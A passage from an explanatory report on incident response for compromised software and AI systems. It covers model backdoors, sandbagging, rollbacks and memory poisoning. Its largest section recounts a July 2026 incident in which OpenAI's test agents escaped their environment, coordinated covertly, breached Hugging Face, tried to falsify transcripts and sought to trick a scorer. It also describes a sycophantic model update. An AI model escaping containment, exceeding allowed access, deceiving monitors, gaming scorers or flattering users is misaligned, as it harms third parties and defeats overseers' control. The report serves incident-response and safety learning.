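Selective repair is usually less disruptive during an incident because most of the system stays in place, but it is also less certain to work, since a single change that responders miss may let the intruder back in. Warp reduces this problem by applying a fix retroactively, but this only helps with attacks that used the flaw being fixed, not with an intruder who logged in with a stolen password.

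Responders who rebuild a system don't need to find every change the intruder made, because they replace the altered programs whether or not they know about the alterations. They do need to trust the installation files, the build tools and the new credentials. These are easier to check than a running system with an intruder in it, and the owner can choose ones that the intruder is unlikely to have reached. Rebuilding requires downtime and labour. It may take only hours if a company can recreate its servers automatically, but it has taken years at the British Library, whose old programs would not run on new servers.

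The better choice also depends on whether responders are restoring programs or data. There is little reason to repair a compromised program if the owner can reinstall a clean copy. But a company's records exist nowhere else, and reinstalling software cannot separate genuine entries from false ones. In the two-cent theft, the company should rebuild the payment program from clean source code but correct the 30 million transactions selectively. For the corrections, it needs only a log of what each customer should have paid, kept where the intruder could not change it, not a system as elaborate as Retro.

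## Repairing or replacing a compromised AI system

A company can rebuild a payment program from clean source code, but a trained model has no source code. The closest equivalent is to retrain it on the same data, which may be what corrupted it. Retraining is also expensive, so owners usually try cheaper fixes first.

### Five ways to deal with a faulty model

Suppose the bicycle company's refund model still approves a refund for anyone who writes "marigold". The quickest measure is a filter that rejects messages containing the word, which the company can install in minutes, but this leaves the model unchanged. To test the filter, the company can send the trigger misspelt, split across lines or translated. It can also count how many harmless messages the filter blocks, such as a customer's question about marigold-yellow handlebar tape. The filter doesn't help against a second trigger that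 nobody has found. Broader filters catch more attacks but also block more legitimate requests.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model learned since then, including any improvements. If somebody planted a backdoor by tampering with the fine-tuning examples in March, February's checkpoint won't have it. Testers can give both versions the prompts that exposed the fault and compare the answers. Rollback requires little beyond storage for the checkpoints. As with backups, it fails if the compromise is older than the checkpoint, and an owner who downloaded a finished model may have no earlier checkpoint.

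The company could instead train the model further on examples of messages that contain "marigold" and get no refund. This takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take about 42 chip-hours if each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second. However, further training may not remove the backdoor. It weakened backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the sleeper agents kept theirs, so a model that stops responding to the trigger in tests may only have learned to respond to a narrower form of it.

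Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. The trainer collects examples of what the model should lose, adjusts the weights to make those responses less likely, and mixes in ordinary examples to protect the model's other abilities. This requires about the same resources as other fine-tuning, plus the work of collecting the examples. It can damage knowledge closely related to what is being removed, and can only target behaviour that someone has already identified.

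A demanding test of unlearning is to train the treated model briefly on a few examples of the removed behaviour. If the behaviour returns much faster than a model without it would learn it, the weights probably still held most of it. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models recovered after training on one correct answer because they still had the ability, but testers who look only at a model's answers cannot distinguish sandbagging from unlearning.

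Retraining from scratch removes whatever came from the old data or training process, provided the owner has corrected both. If the original training used 20 trillion tokens, repeating it would take about 8.3 million chip-hours, or 35 days on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $17 million, 200,000 times the cost of the fine-tuning. The new model also needs its own full audit. If a flawed reward caused the behaviour and nobody has fixed the reward, the new model will probably learn the behaviour again.

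The new data does not have to be perfectly clean. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, so removing 60 percent of the 250 would have defeated it. But if an attacker had planted 2,500, removing 90 percent of them would still leave 250.

An owner who trusts none of these options can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with a whole family of models after the July 2026 incident described in the next section.

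### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

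OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o before it fully understood the cause. The rollback was fast for a service that 500 million people used each week, a figure from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Rolling back an update with five such changes undoes them all at once, while testing every combination means training up to 32 versions of the model.

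The rollback worked because the fault was recent and obvious to users. OpenAI's tests had missed it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the automated evaluations and a small user trial had both looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The release tests could not show that the older version was better, so OpenAI had to rely on people's experience of using the model.

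### Three overlapping faults in Claude

A few months later, users complained for weeks about Claude's answers before Anthropic could explain the problem. The cause was three separate bugs in the software that runs the models. The weights were intact, so a checksum would have matched, and restoring an earlier checkpoint or training the models further would not have helped. The dates and effects below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

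| Bug | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long ones | Corrected routing from 4 September; in place on all platforms by 18 September |
| Wrong server setting | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

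The routing error at first affected only 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, so it was very hard to detect from test scores. If engineers had sent 1,000 test questions through the live service, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. If that spoiled four answers, the score would have dropped by 0.4 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves a score near 80 percent by about 1.3 points. Anthropic also found that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which made the evaluations even less sensitive.

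On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, up to 16 percent in the worst hour. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect them to such an ordinary change. The reports were also contradictory. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others had none. The other two bugs were also active by then. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and through several cloud platforms, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

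In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because two parts of the system calculated probabilities at different levels of precision. The workaround also happened to hide the compiler bug, a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. In August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes, and its behavior could change depending on whether debugging tools were running.

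Anthropic also concluded too early that its repairs were finished. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that listed two issues as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the second issue had affected another model, Claude Opus 3. Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they rolled the change back there too as a precaution.

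Like OpenAI, Anthropic used rollbacks, which ended two of its three faults. OpenAI had one large, recent and obvious change to suspect, while Anthropic first had to work out that there were three causes and then find the changes responsible. Anthropic's case is better evidence than the Microsoft comparison that interactions between parts slow diagnosis, because it shows how this happens, but it is a single case and the company's own account.

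### Descendants of a bad checkpoint

Repairing a model does not repair the models made from it. If a company used a compromised checkpoint to train three models, then fine-tuned four more from each of those, it has 1 + 3 + 12 = 16 models to check. If it then made four more from each of the last 12, it would have 64 to check.

A company can list its own models if it kept records, but nobody has a full list of the models derived from one that anyone can download. A user can adapt and rename such a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, as two House committees point out in a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

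A model can also inherit behaviour from another through training data alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student may come to prefer cats too. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs most consistently when the two models derive from the same original model.

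Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait lasts across generations of models. They trained copies of a small Qwen2.5 model, the teachers, to favour owls, and had each produce 30,000 number sequences. A filter discarded anything except digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, had it generate numbers for the next copy, and continued for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation did so 55.6 percent of the time and the tenth 21.1 percent. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

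When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt used during training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but a probe of the models' activations still detected the trait on every prompt. The researchers then measured how training had shifted the tenth-generation models' activations. When they added this shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 19 percent of its answers, still without the system prompt. Responders who tested the descendants' answers only without that system prompt would have declared them free of the trait. They also might not be able to repeat the probe, because building it required the teacher models.

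The experiment used one strong, harmless trait in one small model. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because most of the number sequences in those lineages had passed the filter. In another lineage, the teacher produced so few usable sequences that the trait did not transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. According to Vo and colleagues, the effect disappeared in that paper's experiments when researchers trained all the weights. That is reassuring about full retraining, but LoRA is popular. Earlier researchers also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

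Biases can sometimes pass between unrelated models as well. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reviews an experiment in which biases passed between Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT models through answers to open-ended requests, even after researchers had removed every specific mention of the bias. Filters did not reliably remove the bias, even when their makers knew what it was. The paper's own results are more encouraging, because simple measures of the text's meaning could identify the bias's subject. An owner who plans to retrain from clean data should therefore find out which models wrote that data.

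### What an agent leaves behind

Replacing an agent's model leaves most of the agent in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers on agents that update themselves from experience and on related systems. It divides such an agent into its model, its memory, its tools and learned skills, and the workflows that pass work between agents. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint restores only the model, and it cannot recall a sent email or reverse a payment.

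Suppose a customer's email tells the bicycle company's agent that orders from a certain address never need a refund check, and the agent saves this as a memory. That evening it summarises the day's memories in a note. A week later it turns the note into a standing rule, which a second agent copies. A filter then blocks a suspicious £900 refund, but the memory is still there. The administrator deletes the memory, but the note, the rule and the copy that came from it remain, and any of them could cause another bad refund.

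Chen and colleagues distinguish between blocking an event, repairing an object and repairing its descendants. They observe that one successful path is enough to prove that an attack works, while a claim of recovery has to cover every place where the influence could return. They advise responders to isolate the bad memory and record its connections before deleting it, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find its descendants. Responders then have to correct each descendant and repeat the original situation after the agent has resumed learning. They can claim recovery only for the descendants they found and tested.

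Research has concentrated on stopping attacks. For example, MAPLE-Guard, which controls what agents write to and read from shared memory, cut the success rate of attacks from 38.2 to 0.9 percent on one benchmark. Its tests did not cover repairing memories already derived from an attack. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing such memories, or on whether a problem returns once an agent resumes learning.

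Better labelling of memories could help. In another benchmark they review, storing each memory with a label showing its source's authority reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9 percent to zero, with almost no change in success on authorised tasks. With such a label, the customer's email would have remained a customer's statement instead of becoming company policy.

Responders also have to identify the right part to repair. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a misaligned model. A company that blamed the model might pay to retrain it and then connect it to the same poisoned memory.

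### AIR, an incident response system for agents

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built AIR, a system that makes an agent respond to its own incidents. Developers write rules in plain language, each specifying the tool that triggers it, the condition to check for and the remedy. When the agent uses that tool, AIR has it check whether the condition holds. If so, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its task. It then writes a new rule, which AIR uses to block similar plans in future.

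When an agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder, one rule requires deleting the copy and checking the folder for others. The researchers tested such rules on three kinds of agent, all running on GPT-5, and judged by hand whether each response succeeded.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Similar incident later prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 that allowed repair | 535 |
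| Does tasks in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

The new rules also helped with other tasks. Over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6, then to zero. The browser agent's repair rate fell from 98 to 77 percent when it had to devise its own remedies instead of using written ones.

Repair was often impossible, despite the high success rates. Xiao and colleagues marked 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident as irreversible, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. These categories accounted for 445 of the 567 incidents. AIR could stop the agent from repeating them but could not undo the harm.

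The researchers also wrote their rules from the descriptions of dangers in the test collections, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar incidents. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5 percent. The researchers did not report a false-alarm test for the coding agent. Safe tasks took 40 to 44 percent longer with AIR in the two settings they timed.

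AIR relies on the agent that caused the incident to assess and repair it. This is reasonable for an unintended mistake but risky if the agent's model has a backdoor or its instructions come from an attacker. The file-copying rule also leaves the gap that Chen and colleagues describe, because deleting the copy does not show whether another program had already read it or passed it on.

### Switching to another model

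An owner who cannot repair a model can switch to another, unless too much depends on the first. A joint report issued in November 2026 by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and another committee compares Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers kept buying the equipment after a 2012 security warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. The chairmen warn that removing a foreign technology takes years once it is embedded. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports this as a forecast for the models themselves, but the chairmen estimate that replacing products derived from these models can take months.

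The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect because crews had to replace its equipment by hand, whereas most programs use a model by sending text to an address and receiving text back. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a company may be able to switch by changing an address and a key. Some companies already use several models at once. DoorDash, a food delivery company that the committees investigated, sends difficult code reviews to an American model and simpler ones to the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, according to IANS's *American company faces China AI scrutiny* (2026).

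Models that share an interface accept the same messages but can still behave differently. A prompt written to prevent one model's mistakes may cause new ones in another, and a company that fine-tuned the old model has to repeat that work on the new one. Suppose a company uses a model in 40 places, and each takes one person three working days to adjust and test. The switch would take one person 120 working days, or a team of four six weeks. The chairmen's estimate of months is therefore plausible for a large company, but a switch seems likely to take years only where nobody knows which products contain the model. Companies can prepare by listing where they use each model and regularly running some of their real work on a second one.

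The interface is also a shared service. Attackers compromised one such interface, LiteLLM, in March 2026. A company that had installed it to avoid depending on one model had come to depend on LiteLLM instead. The replacement model may not be independent of the old one either. The House report cites federal findings that major Chinese developers harvested the outputs of leading American models to copy their abilities. If those findings are correct, a Chinese and an American model could share some inherited behaviour, although evidence that traits pass between different model families is still limited.

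## The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Both companies published detailed accounts, so outsiders can follow the response from both sides. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August.

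The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to prevent harm. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it. The agents got out of the environment by exploiting flaws in a server they all used to install software packages.

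### The warnings before the breach

The agents were supposed to work separately. On 12 May, during a training run, one of them left a note on the package server asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access.

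On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents were supposed to hack things in the test, so signs of hacking may have looked normal.

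Agents kept control of the server for more than a week, until their heavy use brought it down late on 4 July. As with the XZ backdoor, a performance problem exposed the compromise. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created and add-ons that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July, they brought a rebuilt server online, with the known flaw blocked and without the credential that many agents had shared. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software.

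OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again. They had found a different, previously unknown flaw.

The intrusion came from OpenAI's own test, which the company restarted, so rebuilding the server was not the sensible response it would have been to an ordinary intruder. The new server still connected the agents to the outside world, and rebuilding it could not change what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained that model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into parts of their environment that were off limits.

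### Detection and recovery at Hugging Face

Agents concluded that Hugging Face might hold material that would help with the test. Early on Saturday 11 July, they got one of its servers to disclose internal credentials, and that afternoon they ran their first command there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of machines managed as one). According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), they eventually ran code on 41 production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team cut off their network access on Monday 13 July.

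About 58 hours passed between the first leaked credentials and the agents' last recorded action. That is short compared with the median dwell time of 14 days that Mandiant reports, but the agents gained administrator access in less than a quarter of those 58 hours. Hugging Face responded faster than most victims, but too late to contain the attack to one server.

Hugging Face credits the detection to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts and connects related ones. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) summarises the longer timeline that Hugging Face released on 27 July. According to this summary, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority, so responders did not see how the alerts were related while the attack was under way. Rob Lee, writing for the security training organisation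 SANS, adds that the early probes were each too minor to trigger an escalation. These accounts are compatible if the system connected the alerts only late in the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

To recover, Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because responders could not distinguish the test code that agents had scattered there from real rootkits (malware that hides deep in an operating system). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists replacing credentials in bulk and replacing servers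 instead of repairing them among the measures that worked.

Hugging Face also had to confirm that the agents had not altered anything its users download. An agent had changed a private code repository and opened a draft change, but nobody merged or released it. Published packages matched their expected checksums. According to the part of the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content that agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test. The Alliance's post-mortem, released on the same day as the timeline, reported three partial datasets.

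### Analysing 17,000 events after hosted models refused

Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Reading alone, at one minute per event, would have taken a team of ten about three and a half working days. Hugging Face therefore gave the log to AI agents, which reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the days such work usually takes.

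Hugging Face first gave the log to leading models that it could reach only through their developers' services. The models, which Noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

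Some of the evidence was outside Hugging Face's systems. Agents had used a machine belonging to another company's customer as a base, and responders recovered some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the attack. They matched these logs to Hugging Face's records and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Agents performed 7,677 of these on the busiest day, 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds.

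The agents had also encrypted much of what they took. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and responders found the rest after working out the encryption. If the company had replaced only the secrets found by the simple search, the other three quarters could still have worked.

Hugging Face did not report how often GLM-5.2 made mistakes. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, including Greenblatt, later used AI agents to review about 1,300 of OpenAI's transcripts and said their reviewing agents were often unreliable. Responders benefit from fast analysis when they need to know which credentials to revoke, but someone still has to check the most important conclusions.

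The agents' motive was also hard to determine from the logs. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's answers. The outside investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

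The refusals quickly became part of the debate over open-weight models. Nvidia cited them when it launched an alliance to promote open models for cyber defence, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that in some cases open models may help attackers more than defenders. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. That advice is sound whichever side is right about open models in general. Lee thinks a process for requesting exceptions from a provider is no substitute, since responders may not have time to wait for an answer.

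### How OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.)

On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving accounts linked to the package server. Nothing yet suggested a connection with Hugging Face. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and they continued for more than five hours after the alert.

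| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03, 19 July | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine in the cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account |

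Responders needed time to work out what the alert meant, but the delay was harmful because the agents kept working. Stopping the tests at 14:00 would have protected the 956 secrets and done little harm if the alert had turned out to be false.

On 20 July, responders searched files from an outside storage account that the agents had used and found credentials for Hugging Face. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

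Hugging Face had contained the attack a week before OpenAI learned that its own agents had carried it out. Neither company's records were enough to reconstruct the whole incident. The connection was discovered because OpenAI asked for help with a routine cleanup step.

### The key that agents left behind

A discovery on 19 July shows why removing accounts and malware may not be enough. The package server gave administrators digital tokens and accepted any token with a valid signature. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key used to make those signatures. Anyone with the key could create a new administrator token at any time.

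The agents had left the encrypted key on the package server, together with code for making tokens and what was needed to decrypt the key. These files were in an area that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found them and used them to regain administrator access. These agents ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face.

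A responder looking for malicious programs or suspicious accounts could have missed this foothold, since it consisted of stored files and a key that still worked. Replacing the key would have made the files useless, but OpenAI had no reason to replace it because it had not yet discovered the 13 July theft.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories (storage areas on the package server) that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six groups of programs that agents had started. They reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. They blocked agents from reaching the package server, then removed it from the research environment.

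Containing the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down every job that used the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and the models derived from it. Although OpenAI owned all these models and ran them on its own machines, it did not find and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family until 29 July.

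Containment also interrupted OpenAI's main business. On 20 July, the company shut down the service that ran training environments, and it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

### Unforeseen interactions or missed warnings

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of events. Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible, the models rarely gave up, and messages from other agents drew them further from their assignments. OpenAI also says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams.

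There is good evidence for the combination. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The scale would also have been hard to predict. The outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

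The incident resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who misunderstood what was happening to the reactor, OpenAI's responders had correctly identified the message board and the route to other machines two weeks before the breach. The ExploitGym paper had also warned that some tasks might be impossible.

Outside security specialists put more weight on these missed warnings. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls OpenAI negligent for not adding enough monitoring once it knew agents were attacking the package server. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) describes the basic mistake as an old one: every supposedly isolated agent could reach a shared component with network access. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack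 that agents never needed such access because they could have asked a person or another agent to fetch each package and place it in a read-only location.

Hugging Face had also made ordinary mistakes. Noze reports that a configuration error gave one shared account administrator rights over several clusters, which let the agents turn a limited break-in into a serious one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents' speed and autonomy were new, but that they used known methods for which defences already existed.

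Two employees may also have warned executives months before the incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story based partly on emails. The employees said executives answered that testing had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI replied that it takes security concerns seriously.

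The alert on 27 June is easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many other alerts its staff handled in June, and if there were hundreds, this one may have looked unremarkable. Agents had also never organised an attack like this before, which is a reasonable explanation for why OpenAI did not stop the test that day.

It explains the decision to resume on 7 July much less well. By then, responders had found that agents had taken over the server using a flaw that even the server's maker didn't know about, so it was reasonable to expect that the agents might find another. OpenAI fixed the flaw but gave the agents access to a rebuilt version of the same server. From this point on, the specialists' argument is stronger.

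The two explanations also overlap, because unfamiliar behaviour is easier to overlook when different people each see part of it. One team noticed the messages in May, on-call staff saw them in June, and responders found the compromised server in July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance when the server was rebuilt. Information that staff already had did not reach the people who could have kept the tests from restarting.

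### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is now restricting the research network's outside connections with several independent controls, so that one flaw should not be enough to get out of the network. It requires risky model code to run inside separate virtual machines, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that remain. It is also building a tool that can stop every test of a given kind at once.

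The new response rules address what went wrong in June more directly. AI monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the alert was real but let the test continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it. OpenAI is also specifying who may approve a restart, which could prevent another decision like the one on 7 July.

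OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is retrospective, as were Anthropic's tests of the monitors it built after its own incidents. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read.

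Earlier detection would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The alert on 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, far more than the estimated day. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also changing how it trains models to make them less likely to look for a way out when a task is impossible.

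Hugging Face's records support OpenAI's account of the attack and of how the two companies connected their investigations. But the public account of why staff let the test continue in June and restarted testing in July comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. The METR and Redwood Research investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, and CrowdStrike, the security firm that validated key findings, was working on OpenAI's behalf.

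## How response plans and automated responders perform in tests

Organisations write response rules in advance, such as OpenAI's new 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts, because people on call have little time to think and, in a complex system, may understand only part of what they see. The evidence that preparation shortens incidents is thin and comes mostly from surveys and individual cases.

### Plans, rehearsals and deliberate faults

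A playbook is a written procedure for one kind of incident, such as a stolen administrator password. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to a fictional incident. In fault injection, engineers deliberately break part of a real system, for example by switching off a server, to see whether the system and its operators can handle the failure.

A good test of playbooks would randomly assign teams to work with or without one, give them all the same simulated incident, and record how long they took and what they missed. Surveys lack these controls. In IBM's 2022 study of data breaches, a breach cost an average of $2.66 million less at firms that had a response team and tested their plan than at firms that did neither, but firms that test their plans probably differ in other ways too.

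Suppose good backups cut the cost of a breach from $5 million to $3 million, and rehearsing a response plan has no effect. If 80 percent of firms that rehearse have good backups, and only 30 percent of other firms do, a breach will cost rehearsing firms $3.4 million on average and the others $4.4 million. A survey would show that breaches cost rehearsing firms $1 million less, even though the difference is entirely due to backups.

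Individual cases show more clearly how a lack of preparation hinders a response. When CISA helped a US federal agency after a break-in, the agency had never tested its response plan, which hampered the outside responders, according to AllMind AI's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement*. By then the intruders had moved through the network unnoticed for three weeks, and nobody had been continuously watching the alerts from the agency's monitoring software. A rehearsal might have fixed the problems with the plan without revealing the gap in monitoring.

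CISA took down a public code repository linked to a contractor's employee within about eight hours of hearing about it from the journalist Brian Krebs, according to one account that SANS cites. CISA then reset credentials and revoked the employee's access. Its review found that it had no playbook for incidents involving GitHub or cloud services, though one case can't show whether a playbook would have made the takedown faster.

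CISA's two red-team exercises come closer to a controlled test because the team used similar methods against the government body and the water utility. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, reports that CISA stressed effective processes and communication. But the two organisations differed in much more than preparation, and the exercises did not test whether earlier rehearsals had helped the utility.

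Some exercises now deal with AI. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. An exercise like this can reveal that two managers each think the other has the authority to shut a system down, but it doesn't test whether the shutdown command works.

Fault injection can reveal broken safeguards because engineers actually run the command being tested. After its October 2025 outage, AWS planned regular tests of this kind to check how the systems that manage its servers recover. Testing every combination of failures is difficult because there are so many. A system with 50 services has 50 ways for one service to fail, 1,225 ways for two to fail together and 19,600 ways for three. At one test per working day, the single failures would take ten weeks and the pairs nearly five years. The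 accidents that worried Perrow usually involve a combination nobody thought to test, so fault injection is better at finding broken safeguards than at ruling out such accidents.

Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that helps customers with incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree for containment that records which parts of an AI system responders can isolate without interrupting normal service, and the consequences of doing nothing. Saul also advises listing every account, key and role that the system uses. This advice is based on experience rather than measurements, but it addresses problems that slowed real responses. OpenAI's responders, for instance, did not shut down the last checkpoint of the compromised model family until nine days after they discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

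### The 2026 guidance for AI incidents

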